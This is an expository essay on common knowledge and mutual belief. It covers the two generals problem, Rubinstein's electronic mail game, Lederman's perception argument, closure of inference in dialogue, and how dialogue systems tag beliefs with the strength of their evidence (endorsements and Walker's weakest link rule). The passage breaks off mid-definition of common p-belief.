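The classification fits how languages refer to things. People use words like "this" and "that" for what is physically present, pronouns for what someone has just mentioned, and proper names for what a whole community knows. George Washington has a name, but probably no grain of sand has ever had one. Clark and Marshall treat this pattern as indirect evidence that speakers rely on such shortcuts. That seems fair, although the same pattern might arise if speakers chose words by how easily a hearer could find the referent.

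Community membership is not enough by itself to establish common knowledge. If Ann says "the church" and means the one at Stanford, she relies on its being mutually known that she and Bob both belong to the university, which some earlier event, such as a conversation, must have established. Clark and Marshall also assume that Bob is rational, by which they mean that he would draw the same conclusions as Ann. This is the premise about shared standards that Lewis's proof needed.

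### Messages that may not arrive

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy army. If they attack together they will win, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. They have no plan yet, and can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

The first general sends the second a message to attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But the second general won't attack unless he knows that the confirmation arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the generals always need one more level.

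If neither general would attack without any communication, no procedure can lead them to attack and also guarantee that they attack only together. Suppose one could, and take the joint attack with the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacked without knowing whether it had arrived, so he would have attacked even if it had been lost. Since the procedure guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general would then have attacked too. That would be a joint attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the fewest.

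*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), a study of computer networks, gives the general result. When a group carries out an action simultaneously, the action becomes common knowledge among its members. So if a group cannot attain common knowledge, it cannot guarantee simultaneous action.

The problem can arise even when no messages are lost. It does so if every message arrives either at once or a millisecond later, but does not show when it was sent. After a millisecond, the sender knows that the receiver has the message. The receiver cannot rule out that the message was sent at the moment it arrived, so it must wait another millisecond to be sure that the sender knows this. The sender must then allow for that wait. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, so there is no time at which all the levels hold.

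In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to test whether a long but finite series would be good enough. Ann and Bob each choose A or B. On most days A is the right choice for both, and on the rest it is B. With illustrative payoffs, each wins \$10 if both choose correctly. Anyone who chooses B while the other chooses A loses \$15. All other outcomes are worth nothing.

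Only Ann learns what kind of day it is. On a B day, her computer sends a message to Bob's. The computers then automatically confirm every message, including confirmations, until one gets lost. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of getting lost, so the exchange usually goes on for some time. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

If Bob's computer has received nothing, it is probably an A day, so he chooses A. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost, with probability 0.01, or Bob's reply was lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that her message was lost is therefore about 0.503, and in that case Bob chooses A. Choosing B would earn Ann at most 0.497 × 10 − 0.503 × 15, a loss of about \$2.60, so she chooses A even though she knows it is a B day.

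When Bob has sent one reply and heard nothing more, he can reason about Ann in the same way. The argument continues for any number of messages, so both players choose A even after a hundred deliveries, when they have many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge.

### Small differences in perception

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that the generals' trouble remains even when people are face to face and need no messengers. In the sailboat puzzle, Roman and Columba are contestants on a game show. The hosts first show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both players press their buttons, each wins \$1,000. A player who presses alone, or when the mast is not taller, pays \$100. If the new mast is 300 cm tall, pressing seems an easy decision.

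Lederman assumes that the players commonly know three things. First, they can draw the relevant logical conclusions. Second, if the mast looks a certain height to a player, then for all that player knows, it is that height. Third, if it looks a certain height to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other. Lederman bases the 3% on psychological measurements of how well people distinguish sizes, but any small constant would do.

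Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look about 282 cm tall to Roman. After 37 steps the height is

$$0.97^{37} \times 300 \approx 97.2 \text{ cm}$$

One more step moves the argument from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is. The players therefore don't know at the 38th level that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so this is not common knowledge. The argument relies only on the players' ignorance of each other's minds, so each may know their own mind perfectly.

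The same method works for width, shape and colour. Lederman uses it to argue that the players do not commonly know that the object is a boat rather than a giant piece of canvas. A more ambitious version changes how Roman himself might look to Columba until, many levels up, he might be a rock. Rocks know nothing, so the players would have no common knowledge of anything. Lederman concedes that this version needs strong premises about what is public between the players, and he does not claim to have proved that common knowledge never occurs.

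### Replies

Daniel Immerman replied to Lederman in 2022 by rejecting the premise about perception. He argues that people can sometimes know that a thing does not look slightly different to someone else, and that such cases are widespread. Even fairly unusual cases would matter, because Lederman's argument moves step by step through a series of possible appearances, and an exception blocks it unless there is a way round.

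A more radical reply is to stop treating common knowledge as a series. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, proposes that a group has it when its members are united in a single state of mind of a kind that can only have true contents. Signals that work the same way in both directions, such as eye contact, produce this state. On this view, a failure at the 38th level need not show that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge. But a defender of the view must explain what being united gives each of them individually, because each has a separate button to press.

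Bozdag and Roy hold that Lewis's series of reasons survives such doubts. In their account, Roman has reason to believe that if the mast were slightly shorter than 300 cm, Columba might take it to be shorter still. But he has no reason to believe that it *is* slightly shorter, so he can't use the conditional to draw a conclusion about her, and Lederman's steps cannot begin.

How far this helps depends on what counts as a reason. Lederman says the premises remain at least as plausible if we replace "know" with "justifiedly believe". Roman is then not justified in believing that the mast doesn't look 291 cm tall to Columba, and the steps lead down to 97 cm as before. Bozdag and Roy avoid this because, in their model, both players have reason to believe that the mast is exactly 300 cm tall, and that the other has reason to believe this too. People judging by eye rarely have grounds for believing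 anything so exact. The reply is easier to accept if a reason is just some evidence in favour, but in that sense people can have reason to believe contradictory things, as with Nixon's pacifism.

Bozdag and Roy leave the case of the generals for future work, though they expect Lewis's definition to help there too. Suppose that 99 in 100 messengers get through, that both generals are aware of this, and that neither expects a reply. When a message arrives, the second general has it, and the first has good reason to believe that he does. Its arrival can then serve as a shared situation, so a single message is enough for an endless series of reasons.

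The definition doesn't require each general to exclude every possibility of error, but the first general will still attack alone one time in a hundred, and the proof that no procedure can guarantee a joint attack still stands. If losing an army is bad enough, he should stay where he is, even though he has reason to believe that his message arrived. He needs to know how strong that reason is. *Common p-belief* takes this into account by requiring each level to hold with at least a certain probability.

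In the electronic mail game, the players eventually lack even a reason to believe. Because the computers always reply, silence is evidence that a message was lost. Whoever sent the last message should think it slightly more likely than not that it never arrived, and so has no reason to believe that it did. Lewis's first condition therefore fails if we take the arrival of that message as the shared situation.

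But people don't usually have to confirm every message. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, argues that Rubinstein's result depends entirely on the unnecessary simplifying assumption that they do. Suppose the players decide for themselves whether to write, and Ann sends one message on B days, to which Bob does not reply, so she learns nothing from his silence. If she chooses B after sending the message and he chooses B after receiving it, she can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 15 = \$9.75, and neither of them gains by doing anything else. They coordinate almost every time with very few levels of knowledge.

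### Whether conventions need common knowledge

Lewis built common knowledge into his definition of a convention, which Binmore considers a mistake. In Aumann's model, a fact becomes common knowledge only through an event that could not have occurred without everyone knowing it. In a country of millions, somebody is always asleep or abroad, and others know this. Binmore argues that if a convention had to be common knowledge, a new one could hardly ever become established in a large society.

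Binmore instead explains conventions by trial and error. In Hume's example, two men rowing a boat adjust their strokes until the boat moves smoothly, and they need not think about each other's thoughts. Once they have a rhythm, neither gains by changing it alone. This explains how a convention can arise and last, but it doesn't show that people who follow one lack expectations about each other.

Sillari takes a position between Lewis and Binmore. He argues that common knowledge may belong in an accurate description of human conventions, but that we don't need it to explain why following them is rational. Lewis also requires only common reason to believe, which is easier to satisfy than Binmore's argument assumes.

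Sillari discusses a further distinction in Lewis that reduces the problem of large numbers. People can know a convention case by case, without any belief about the population as a whole. For example, a driver on a narrow road needs to expect the approaching car to keep to its side. She can have reason to believe that it will, and that its driver expects the same of her, even though millions of other motorists have never heard of either of them.

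Lederman goes further and denies that even the two drivers need common knowledge. In the game show, Roman should press if he knows that Columba will, and he can know this from experience. People have generally done their part when an action was obviously best for everyone and they could see one another paying attention. Lederman admits that working out the details of such a theory would take much empirical work. Conversation may require more knowledge of what others know than pressing a button does, but Lederman suggests that two levels might be enough even for conversation.

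## Why sharing beliefs is not the same as sharing conclusions

People in conversation leave much unsaid and rely on each other to infer it. In standard logics of common belief, this always succeeds, because if p and "if p then q" are both common belief, then so is q. Logicians call this principle *closure*. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that when a fact is common knowledge, so is everything it implies.

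The argument goes up one level at a time. Ann and Bob both believe p and "if p then q", so both believe q. Ann also believes that Bob believes p and "if p then q", so she believes that he believes q, and so on. The first step assumes that Ann and Bob each draw the conclusion. The second assumes that Ann expects Bob to draw it, and the third assumes that she expects him to expect her to draw it.

Standard models build in all these assumptions together. Everyone in such a model knows every tautology. Since this is true in every possible world, everyone also knows that everyone knows every tautology. Lederman points out that repeating this step makes every tautology common knowledge. So a theorist who meant to assume only that people reason perfectly has also assumed that their perfect reasoning is common knowledge.

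Aumann argued in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to an event, the two probabilities must be equal. The proof assumes that both people revise their probabilities by the standard rule, and also that it is common knowledge that they do. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that the second assumption matters. It constructs models in which both people follow the rule in the actual world, but this is not common knowledge, and they openly disagree. The same distinction applies to deduction, since Ann and Bob may both have concluded q while Ann is still wondering whether Bob has.

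### A call about a pension

*Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) studies recordings of a Philadelphia radio show on which a host, Harry, gave callers financial advice. One caller, Joe, was discussing Individual Retirement Accounts (IRAs) for the tax years 1981 and 1982. Harry told him that IRAs had been available to people who were not in an existing pension plan. Joe replied that his employer had a pension. "Then you're not eligible for eighty one," said Harry. Joe answered, "I see, but I am for 82."

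If closure held, Harry's conclusion would have been common belief as soon as Joe mentioned the pension, and there would have been no point in saying it. Many designers of dialogue systems had adopted a rule against telling people what they already know or could infer, and by that rule Harry should not have spoken.

Harry may have had another reason to state his conclusion. In what appears to be an earlier part of the same call, he told Joe there was no reason not to have an IRA for the previous year. Harry also withdrew that advice by stating a conclusion that contradicts it.

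Closure treats four states as one:

| State | In the pension call |
|---|---|
| The premises are mutual | Harry and Joe both believe the rule and the fact about the pension, and each takes the other to believe them |
| Each could infer the conclusion | Both know enough to work out that Joe is not eligible |
| Each has inferred it | Both have worked it out |
| Each takes the other to have inferred it | Harry thinks Joe has worked it out, and Joe thinks Harry has |

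People could draw countless conclusions that they never do, usually because they have no use for them. Another caller, Jane, had to choose between a lump sum of about \$17,000 and an annuity of \$125.45 a month. Harry told her to take the money, because she was "only getting 1500 a year" from the annuity and could easily earn 10 per cent on the lump sum. Jane could have multiplied by twelve herself, but she could also have worked out what the annuity paid per week or over twenty years, and until Harry gave his advice she had little reason to do one calculation rather than another. According to Walker, Harry stated the yearly figure to give her a reason to follow the advice.

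People can also credit each other with an inference that neither has made. For example, two friends might order dinner, each assuming that the other has added up the prices and checked that they have enough cash, when in fact neither has.

*Mutual inference* requires that both people have drawn the conclusion and that each believes the other has drawn it. This does not guarantee the endless series, since Joe might doubt whether Harry realises that Joe has understood. Harry's remark covers the higher levels too. Both men hear it, each has reason to believe that the other hears it, and it indicates to both that Joe is not eligible. The remark is therefore a new shared situation that supports the conclusion directly, so neither man has to rely on the other to have worked it out. Joe still has to accept what Harry says, and his "I see" is some evidence that he does.

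In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, Walker suggests two motives for remarks like Harry's. A speaker may want to show that he has made the inference, or to make sure his partner has the conclusion in time to use it. Walker expects such remarks to be more common when the inference is hard or important, or when the task requires the partners to draw the same conclusions. The pension call fits both motives. Walker's simulations of two agents furnishing a house together vary the conditions one at a time.

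### Reasons without beliefs

Lewis's theory leaves room for these differences because it separates reasons to believe from beliefs. Let A be the conversation up to Joe's remark about his pension. A indicates both premises to both men. Cubitt and Sugden assume in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* that if a situation indicates two things to someone, it also indicates their conjunction and whatever they imply. So A indicates to both men that Joe is not eligible. If each also has reason to believe that they share standards of inference, Lewis's proof shows that each has reason to believe this conclusion, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on.

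Closure therefore holds for reasons to believe, at least on these assumptions, but it can fail for beliefs. Lewis's series is a chain of implications, so Joe can have reason to believe that he is not eligible before the thought has occurred to him.

As Vromen explains, the rationality that turns reasons into beliefs comes in degrees, and each further level of belief requires more of it. Harry can believe that Joe is not eligible just by making the inference himself. To believe that Joe believes it, Harry also needs a reason to think that Joe has made the inference. At the next level, he needs a reason to think that Joe believes Harry has made it. The two premises about pensions do not supply these extra reasons, which concern how well people think.

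Cubitt and Sugden work out what would be enough to turn the whole series of reasons into beliefs. A *faultless reasoner* believes everything that he has reason to believe. Suppose everyone in the group is one, and let F be the proposition that they all are. Suppose too that A is a shared situation for F as well as for q, so that everyone's faultlessness is itself in the open. If $B_i(q)$ means that i actually believes q, the second level of belief follows in six lines:

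1. $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(q))$, by Lewis's argument.
2. $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, F)$, because A is a shared situation for F.
3. $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, F \wedge R_j(q))$, by putting lines 1 and 2 together.
4. $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, B_j(q))$, because a faultless reasoner with reason to believe q believes q.
5. $R_i(B_j(q))$, because i has reason to believe that A holds.
6. $B_i(B_j(q))$, because i is faultless.

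Line 2 is essential. If Harry and Joe were both faultless but Harry had no reason to think Joe was, Harry would believe that Joe had *reason* to believe the conclusion, but not that Joe believed it. Lederman draws the same distinction about Aumann's theorem, between an assumption that is true of everyone and one that is also common knowledge.

Cubitt and Sugden acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic and that Lewis did not intend them. Margaret Gilbert applies the idealisation to imaginary people instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gives each person a "smooth reasoner" counterpart, who starts from what that person knows and draws every logical conclusion without limits of time or memory. The endless series is true of these counterparts, but it is true of the real people only if they know everything their counterparts work out, and Gilbert does not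 explicitly claim that they do. Paternotte objects to this kind of approach in *Realistic common knowledge* because we learn nothing about the state of the actual individuals if common knowledge is whatever perfect reasoners could deduce. The objection seems right, at least if we want to know whether Joe will now open an account.

### Listing what a person is aware of

Sillari argues in *Common Knowledge and Convention* that standard models need an extra component if they are to separate reasons from beliefs. That component is an *awareness set*, a list of propositions for each person. In this framework, a proposition is on Joe's list if he is rational enough to believe it once he has reason to. Writing $\mathrm{Aw}_i(q)$ for "q is in i's awareness set", we get:

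$$B_i(q) \leftrightarrow R_i(q) \wedge \mathrm{Aw}_i(q)$$

If "Joe is not eligible" is missing from Joe's list, he has reason to believe it but does not believe it. Harry can still believe it, because he has his own list. Higher levels work the same way. Harry believes that Joe believes the conclusion if he has reason to believe this and "Joe believes he is not eligible" is on Harry's list. With suitable lists, we can represent any of the four states in the pension call and stop the series of beliefs at any level.

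This flexibility is also the proposal's weakness. Vromen agrees with Paternotte's 2011 criticism that awareness sets lack explanatory power because they reduce rationality to a list of propositions that the theorist takes as given. If we ask why Joe missed the conclusion, the only answer is that it was not on his list. We also cannot tell from the list whether repeating the rule would help him.

Vromen suggests a possible reason why higher levels of actual belief are so much harder for people to reach. Each step in Lewis's proof is simple, but each further level combines more reasons, so the compound reasons soon become complicated. Vromen presents this only as a direction for further research, and it would not explain why someone misses an inference as short as Joe's.

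### Walker's rule for drawing a conclusion

Walker puts the limit on the premises instead. A proposition is *salient* to an agent when it is currently available in the agent's working memory. An agent may believe thousands of things, but only a few are salient at any moment, and as new ones come in, others drop out. When one agent says something to another, it becomes salient to the hearer. Walker then replaces the usual rule of inference with this one, where $\mathrm{Sal}_i(p)$ means that p is salient to i:

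$$\mathrm{Sal}_i(p) \wedge B_i(p) \wedge \mathrm{Sal}_i(p \rightarrow q) \wedge B_i(p \rightarrow q) \;\rightarrow\; B_i(q)$$

An agent that believes both premises infers q only if both are in working memory together. The rule covers one step at a time, so the agent can draw a further conclusion from q only if q is also salient.

Walker gives the example of two people walking to work. One suggests taking Walnut Street and adds that it is shorter. The other already knew this but may not have been thinking about it, in which case it could not help her decide until the remark reminded her.

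An awareness set is a list of conclusions that the theorist has to fill in. Under Walker's rule, whether an agent reaches a conclusion depends on what it has recently heard or recalled, so we can often predict when it will fail to reach one and know what would prevent the failure. Two agents with the same beliefs can reach different conclusions because one of them heard a premise more recently. A program that keeps only a list of mutual beliefs could not represent this difference. Walker's agents can therefore distinguish between what the partners have discussed and what they have mutually inferred from it.

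The rule still assumes that an agent draws the conclusion automatically once both premises are salient. Walker notes that real people may not have time to make every relevant inference, especially while they are also listening and planning what to say. In the pension call, someone had just stated each premise, so by the rule both men should already have reached the conclusion. Salience alone therefore does not explain why Harry stated it. Walker's recordings also suggest this, since speakers who spelled out an inference usually did so while its premises were still fresh. Harry could not tell whether Joe had put the two premises together, and may not have wanted to assume that he had.

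### How mutual inference fails

Suppose Harry had said nothing and moved on to another kind of investment. Joe might have been trying to remember the details of his pension and never have connected it with the rule. Harry would then treat the matter as settled, while Joe went off to open an account for 1981. Asking Joe about the premises would not uncover the problem, because he would correctly say that people in pension plans were not eligible and that his company had a pension.

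Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same remarks. Harry's rule was about participants in a pension plan, but Joe said only that he worked for a company that had one. Walker restates this as "You have an existing pension plan", which is probably what Joe meant. But if a caller said the same words and had never joined his company's plan, Harry would conclude that the caller was not eligible, while the caller would conclude that he was. Each may assume that the other agrees, since his own answer seems obvious to him.

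If we write out every assumption, these two did not share all the premises, because Harry believed that the caller was in the plan and the caller did not. But people do not spell out every assumption in conversation. Harry inferred "is in the plan" from "works for a company with a pension" by default, probably without noticing. Bozdag and Roy make the general point that shared standards of reasoning go beyond logical omniscience, since they include common-sense inferences that new evidence can overturn. So two perfect logicians could still reach different conclusions here, much as the British and the American colonists did in Campigotto's example.

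An artificial agent would need to tell these failures apart because they need different remedies. If Joe has forgotten the rule, repeating it may be enough. Repeating it to the caller who never joined the plan would only make him more certain that he is eligible. Harry would have to state his conclusion, or the assumption behind it, so that the caller could object. In Walker's 1992 model, a speaker who means the hearer to infer q from p must therefore separately assume that the hearer believes p licenses q in the context. The hearer can understand p and still not believe this.

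Joe's reply about 1982 is a case where such an inference succeeded. Harry stressed "eighty one", which suggested that Joe *was* eligible for another year. His words did not logically imply this, so even a logically omniscient listener could have missed it. Joe's answer that he was eligible for 1982 showed Harry that he had understood the hint.

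## Tagging beliefs with the strength of their evidence

When Joe answered "but I am for 82", Harry had good evidence that Joe had followed him. An "uh huh" would have shown only that Joe was still listening. If Joe had simply gone on to ask about bonds, Harry's only evidence would have been that Joe didn't object. A program that records all three outcomes as "mutually believed" loses these differences, so it has no basis for choosing which belief to give up first when something goes wrong. Walker's models attach a tag, or *endorsement*, to each belief to record the kind of evidence behind it.

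### Reasons instead of numbers

The idea comes from work on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. Many of these programs attach a number between 0 and 1 to each rule. *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty* (Cohen and Grinberg, 1983) describes an investment advice program with two such rules. The program uses the first, with a strength of 0.6, to infer that an elderly client dislikes risk. It uses the second, with a strength of 0.8, to infer that a client who dislikes risk should hold mostly bonds. It multiplies the two strengths, so its recommendation of bonds for an elderly client has a strength of 0.48.

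The result is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. The 0.6 might be the proportion of old people who dislike risk, or how confident the expert felt. A single number also doesn't show how much evidence there is. In an example from *Belief Maintenance With Uncertainty*, we might believe just as strongly that Rick likes mathematics after he has taken one course as after he has enjoyed many.

In Cohen and Grinberg's best example, a court convicted a man on eyewitness testimony, and it later emerged that another man, who looked very much like him, had committed the crime. Relying on eyewitness testimony means assuming that people look different enough to tell apart. Once that assumption failed, the testimony was no longer good evidence of his guilt. A program that had stored only "guilty, 0.9" would have no record of the assumption, and so no basis for revising the belief.

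They therefore propose that a program should record the reasons themselves, such as "direct evidence", "assumption" or "corroborated", and rank them. Paul Cohen developed the proposal in his book *Heuristic reasoning about uncertainty* (1985). Programs could already track which beliefs rested on which others, so they could withdraw a conclusion when its premise failed, a technique called *reason maintenance*. But Jon Doyle's 1979 system, the standard example, treated every kind of support alike.

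Endorsements also let a program require better evidence for some purposes than for others. Cohen and colleagues remark in *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987) that we may trust a used-car salesman about last night's football result, but not where his own interests are at stake.

It is hard to decide which endorsements a conclusion should get. In Cohen's program SOLOMON, a conclusion inherited every endorsement of its premises. Cohen and colleagues admit that a reason to doubt a premise is not always a reason to doubt the conclusion, and that the lists of endorsements became very long after a few inferences.

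Their next program, HMMM, tried to work out which plan a computer user was following. It tagged each of the user's actions "could be a mistake" and erased the tag if the next action continued the same plan. But a second action makes a mistake less likely without ruling it out, so they brought back numerical weights for endorsements that support each other. They also worried about where endorsements come from, since a tag like "could be a mistake" has no meaning in the program beyond the rules that use it.

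Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* argues that probability theory is sufficient if people use it correctly and treat probabilities as measures of belief, not as frequencies. On this view, 0.6 is a degree of belief. A probabilistic program could also handle the lookalike if its designer had included "nobody else looks like the accused" as a separate uncertain proposition. So the trouble in the criminal case comes from keeping only the final number, and a designer can avoid it with or without endorsements.

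### Strength as resistance to challenge

Galliers (1990), in *Belief revision and a theory of communication*, adapted the idea to agents that learn from each other. She extended a reason-maintenance system so that it no longer had to take new information as true. In her theory, a belief is strong if it persists when challenged. An agent treats all its current beliefs as certain, but gives up some more readily than others.

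Cawsey, Galliers and colleagues, in *Automating the librarian* (1992), describe how this works. Only an agent's basic assumptions carry endorsements, which rank as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. clear perception
2. firm testimony, or information about the specific case
3. unclear perception
4. hesitant testimony, or a generalisation that holds by default
5. ethical or social values, which may themselves be strong or weak
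6. mere hypothesis

When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent works out which consistent sets of beliefs it could adopt, including sets that reject the new information. It first compares them by *connectivity*, preferring the set that gives additional support to the most core beliefs, the ones that matter most in the situation. If there is a tie, it prefers the set with the better endorsed assumptions. If there is still a tie, it chooses the set that requires the least change, though several sets may remain equally good.

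In their example, a woman returns to a garage to collect her car, which has broken down again. She expects a bill, because garages usually charge for repairs. The assistant tells her that he doesn't think there is anything to pay. His hesitant testimony ranks equally with her generalisation about garages, so the third test decides between them, and she still expects a bill. Then the owner confirms that there is nothing to pay. This firm testimony outranks her generalisation, so she changes her mind.

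The order of the tests is questionable because connectivity comes first, so an agent could reject something it has clearly seen in favour of a guess that explains more of its core beliefs. Galliers's theory also leaves the earlier problem of inheritance open. Conclusions get no endorsements of their own, because it is not obvious how to calculate an endorsement from several different ones.

Cawsey and colleagues built the theory into a simple automated librarian with several modules. In one test, based on a recorded library conversation, a user wants material on relations between Greece and Turkey since 1974 and firmly rejects the history database. The module that chooses databases receives this message through another module, which it classes as ignorant about databases. It therefore downgrades the message to weak evidence, keeps its own belief and explains its reasons, and the user concedes.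 The program handled only a few restricted problems and was unacceptably slow even at those. It shows that an agent can decide how far to trust a message, but is little evidence that such agents decide well.

### Five assumptions behind a remark

Walker uses a simpler ranking and passes tags on to conclusions. She takes the conversation so far as the shared situation in Lewis's definition. What a remark indicates then depends on assumptions that the speaker makes about the hearer. In the 1996 version of the model, Ann makes five assumptions when she says something to Bob:

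1. **Attention:** Bob attends to the remark.
2. **Hearing:** he hears it correctly.
3. **Meaning:** he grasps the proposition she meant.
4. **Inference:** he draws any further conclusion she intended.
5. **Acceptance:** he believes what she asserted, or intends to do what she proposed.

Each assumption carries one of three endorsements. A *hypothesis* is an expectation with little evidence behind it, a *default* comes from a default inference, and *linguistic* means that the hearer has said something that shows the assumption to be true. The tags change as follows:

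1. When Ann speaks, all five assumptions start as hypotheses. She presumably expected her remark to have some effect, but Bob has not yet shown any.
2. If Bob's next turn gives stronger evidence against an assumption, Ann drops that assumption.
3. If he raises no objection, all five rise to default.
4. Some replies also raise particular assumptions to linguistic.
5. Ann's belief that Bob has accepted the remark gets the lowest tag among the five.

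Step 4 follows a table in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*:

| Bob's next turn | Assumptions raised to linguistic |
|---|---|
| A prompt, such as "uh huh" | Attention |
| A repetition | Attention, hearing |
| A paraphrase | Attention, hearing, meaning |
| A conclusion drawn from the remark | Attention, hearing, meaning, inference |
| Anything else without an objection | None |

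Step 5 is the *weakest link rule*. If a belief q rests on assumptions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and e stands for endorsement, then:

$$e(q) = \min\big(e(a_1), \dots, e(a_n)\big)$$

Step 3 needs justification, since people often keep their doubts to themselves. Walker assumes that partners in a problem-solving conversation follow a "collaborative principle", which says that anyone who detects a conflict between the partners' beliefs must show it as soon as possible. If Bob follows this principle, Ann can take his lack of objection as evidence that he accepts what she said.

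The principle also saves work. If Bob waits twenty minutes before objecting, he and Ann will have to revisit every conclusion she has drawn from her remark in the meantime. But the principle applies only to conflicts that someone has detected. For example, a caller who has never joined his company's pension plan has no reason to interrupt Harry if the caller thinks they agree. Silence is also weaker evidence of agreement when objecting is awkward, such as when the speaker is the hearer's boss.

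Walker's 1992 model had five levels of endorsement:

$$\text{hypothesis} < \text{default} < \text{inference} < \text{linguistic} < \text{physical}$$

By 1996 she had dropped "inference" and "physical", because three levels are enough for most of the important distinctions about mutual belief. "Physical" is easy to do without because Ann can see that a candle is burning, but not whether Bob accepts a remark about it.

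The loss of "inference" matters more. Once Joe had mentioned his company's pension, the 1992 model tagged the assumption that Harry had drawn the conclusion about 1981 as "inference", because Harry had everything he needed to draw it. When Harry stated the conclusion, the tag rose to "linguistic". The simpler scheme has no separate tag for a conclusion that someone could easily have drawn. But ranking "inference" above "default" was generous to the hearer, since people often fail to put two premises together.

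### One remark and two replies

Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a trip to an island. Ann tells Bob that the bridge is shut tomorrow, intending him to infer that they will need the ferry. In one version, he repeats "Shut tomorrow". In the other, he changes the subject by asking whether she has rung the hotel.

| Assumption about Bob | Before he replies | After the repetition | After the change of subject |
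|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | hypothesis | linguistic | default |
| Hearing | hypothesis | linguistic | default |
| Meaning | hypothesis | default | default |
| Inference | hypothesis | default | default |
| Acceptance | hypothesis | default | default |
| **Weakest link** | **hypothesis** | **default** | **default** |

By the weakest link rule, Ann's belief that Bob has accepted the remark gets the same tag after either reply. The tags on the beliefs beneath it become useful when something goes wrong. Suppose Bob sets off towards the bridge the next morning. If he had repeated her words, Ann could rule out mishearing and ask whether he had forgotten the ferry or hadn't believed her. If he had changed the subject, she would first have to find out whether he had heard her.

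A fuller reply, such as "So we'd need the ferry", raises the first four assumptions to linguistic. That is enough to raise Ann's belief that Bob has *understood* her to linguistic. Her belief that he has *accepted* the remark stays at default, because he could still say he doubts the bridge is shut.

No reply in Walker's table raises acceptance above default. She leaves out explicit replies like "I agree" because she considers their analysis straightforward. The obvious extension would be to let "I agree" raise the acceptance assumption to linguistic. By the weakest link rule, Ann's belief that Bob has accepted her remark would still be a default, because the phrase gives little evidence about what he heard or understood. He might have thought Ann said that the *fridge* was shut.

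To raise all five assumptions, Bob would have to say something like "I agree, so we'd need the ferry". This seems sensible, since people often ask for both agreement and a sign of understanding when a mistake would be serious. For example, a nurse may have a patient agree to a treatment and then explain it in their own words.

### Taking the minimum or multiplying

If we replace the tags with probabilities, the weakest link rule can look far too generous. Suppose the first four assumptions, which together amount to understanding, each have a probability of 0.9. The lowest of the four is 0.9. If they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is only

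$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

But the assumptions are not independent. Bob cannot hear the remark correctly without attending to it, and he can hardly grasp what Ann meant without hearing it. If 0.9 is the overall probability of each assumption, and each can hold only when the one before it does, then the probability that all four hold is that of the last, 0.9. Multiplying is correct if each 0.9 is the probability that a step succeeds *given* that the earlier steps have. If we know only the four overall probabilities, the probability that all four hold can be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, so taking the smallest of the four gives the highest possible answer.

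This optimism does more harm in long plans. Suppose Ann and Bob have discussed twenty arrangements, and Bob has not objected to any of them. Under the weakest link rule, the whole plan gets the same tag as any one arrangement. But if each arrangement has an independent 0.95 chance of being truly agreed, the chance that all twenty are agreed is about 0.36. An agent that relies only on tags has no reason to check a long plan more carefully than a short one.

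The rule fits better with *possibility theory*, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978. Its *necessity* measure can be read as how surprising it would be if a proposition turned out false. "Bob heard and understood" is false if either part is false, so finding it false is only as surprising as the less surprising of those two failures. The necessity of a conjunction is therefore the minimum of the necessities of its parts, whether or not they are independent. This requires only a ranking, which is all Walker has. The weakest link rule is correct if an endorsement measures how surprised Ann should be to find that she was wrong. It fails only if we take the endorsement to measure how often she will be wrong.

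A bare ranking also makes it hard to combine several pieces of weak evidence for the same conclusion. Cohen and Grinberg ask whether a drunk eyewitness should count for more than a dozen respectable but circumstantial stories, and admit that it is difficult to say. In possibility theory, a conclusion supported by several separate arguments usually gets the strength of the best one, so a dozen weak arguments count for no more than one. Walker's scheme likewise has no rule for combining defaults into something stronger.

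Suppose Bob never objects if he is convinced, and objects half the time if he isn't. If Ann starts with even odds that he is convinced, one turn without an objection raises the probability to 2/3. Five such turns raise it to 32/33, assuming an unconvinced Bob decides independently each turn whether to object. In Walker's model, his acceptance would be a default after one turn and after five.

However, Bob may not decide afresh each time. If he says nothing because he is too polite to contradict Ann, she learns nothing from the later turns that she did not learn from the first. An agent that does not add up weak evidence avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it also wastes evidence that is independent. HMMM brings back numerical weights, which suggests that builders of such systems will sometimes consider this too great a loss.

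### How strong are the higher levels?

In Walker's model, a mutual belief has one tag for the whole series of levels. Using a single tag would be a serious mistake if every level carried its own risk of error. With an independent 1 per cent risk at each level, the chance that the first hundred levels all hold is about 0.37.

In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed a theory of when the risk does not build up. A person *p-believes* something if she gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

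As in Lewis's theory, something finite can support the whole series. Let $B^p(q)$ be the event that everyone p-believes q. Then q is common p-belief whenever an event F has happened such that:

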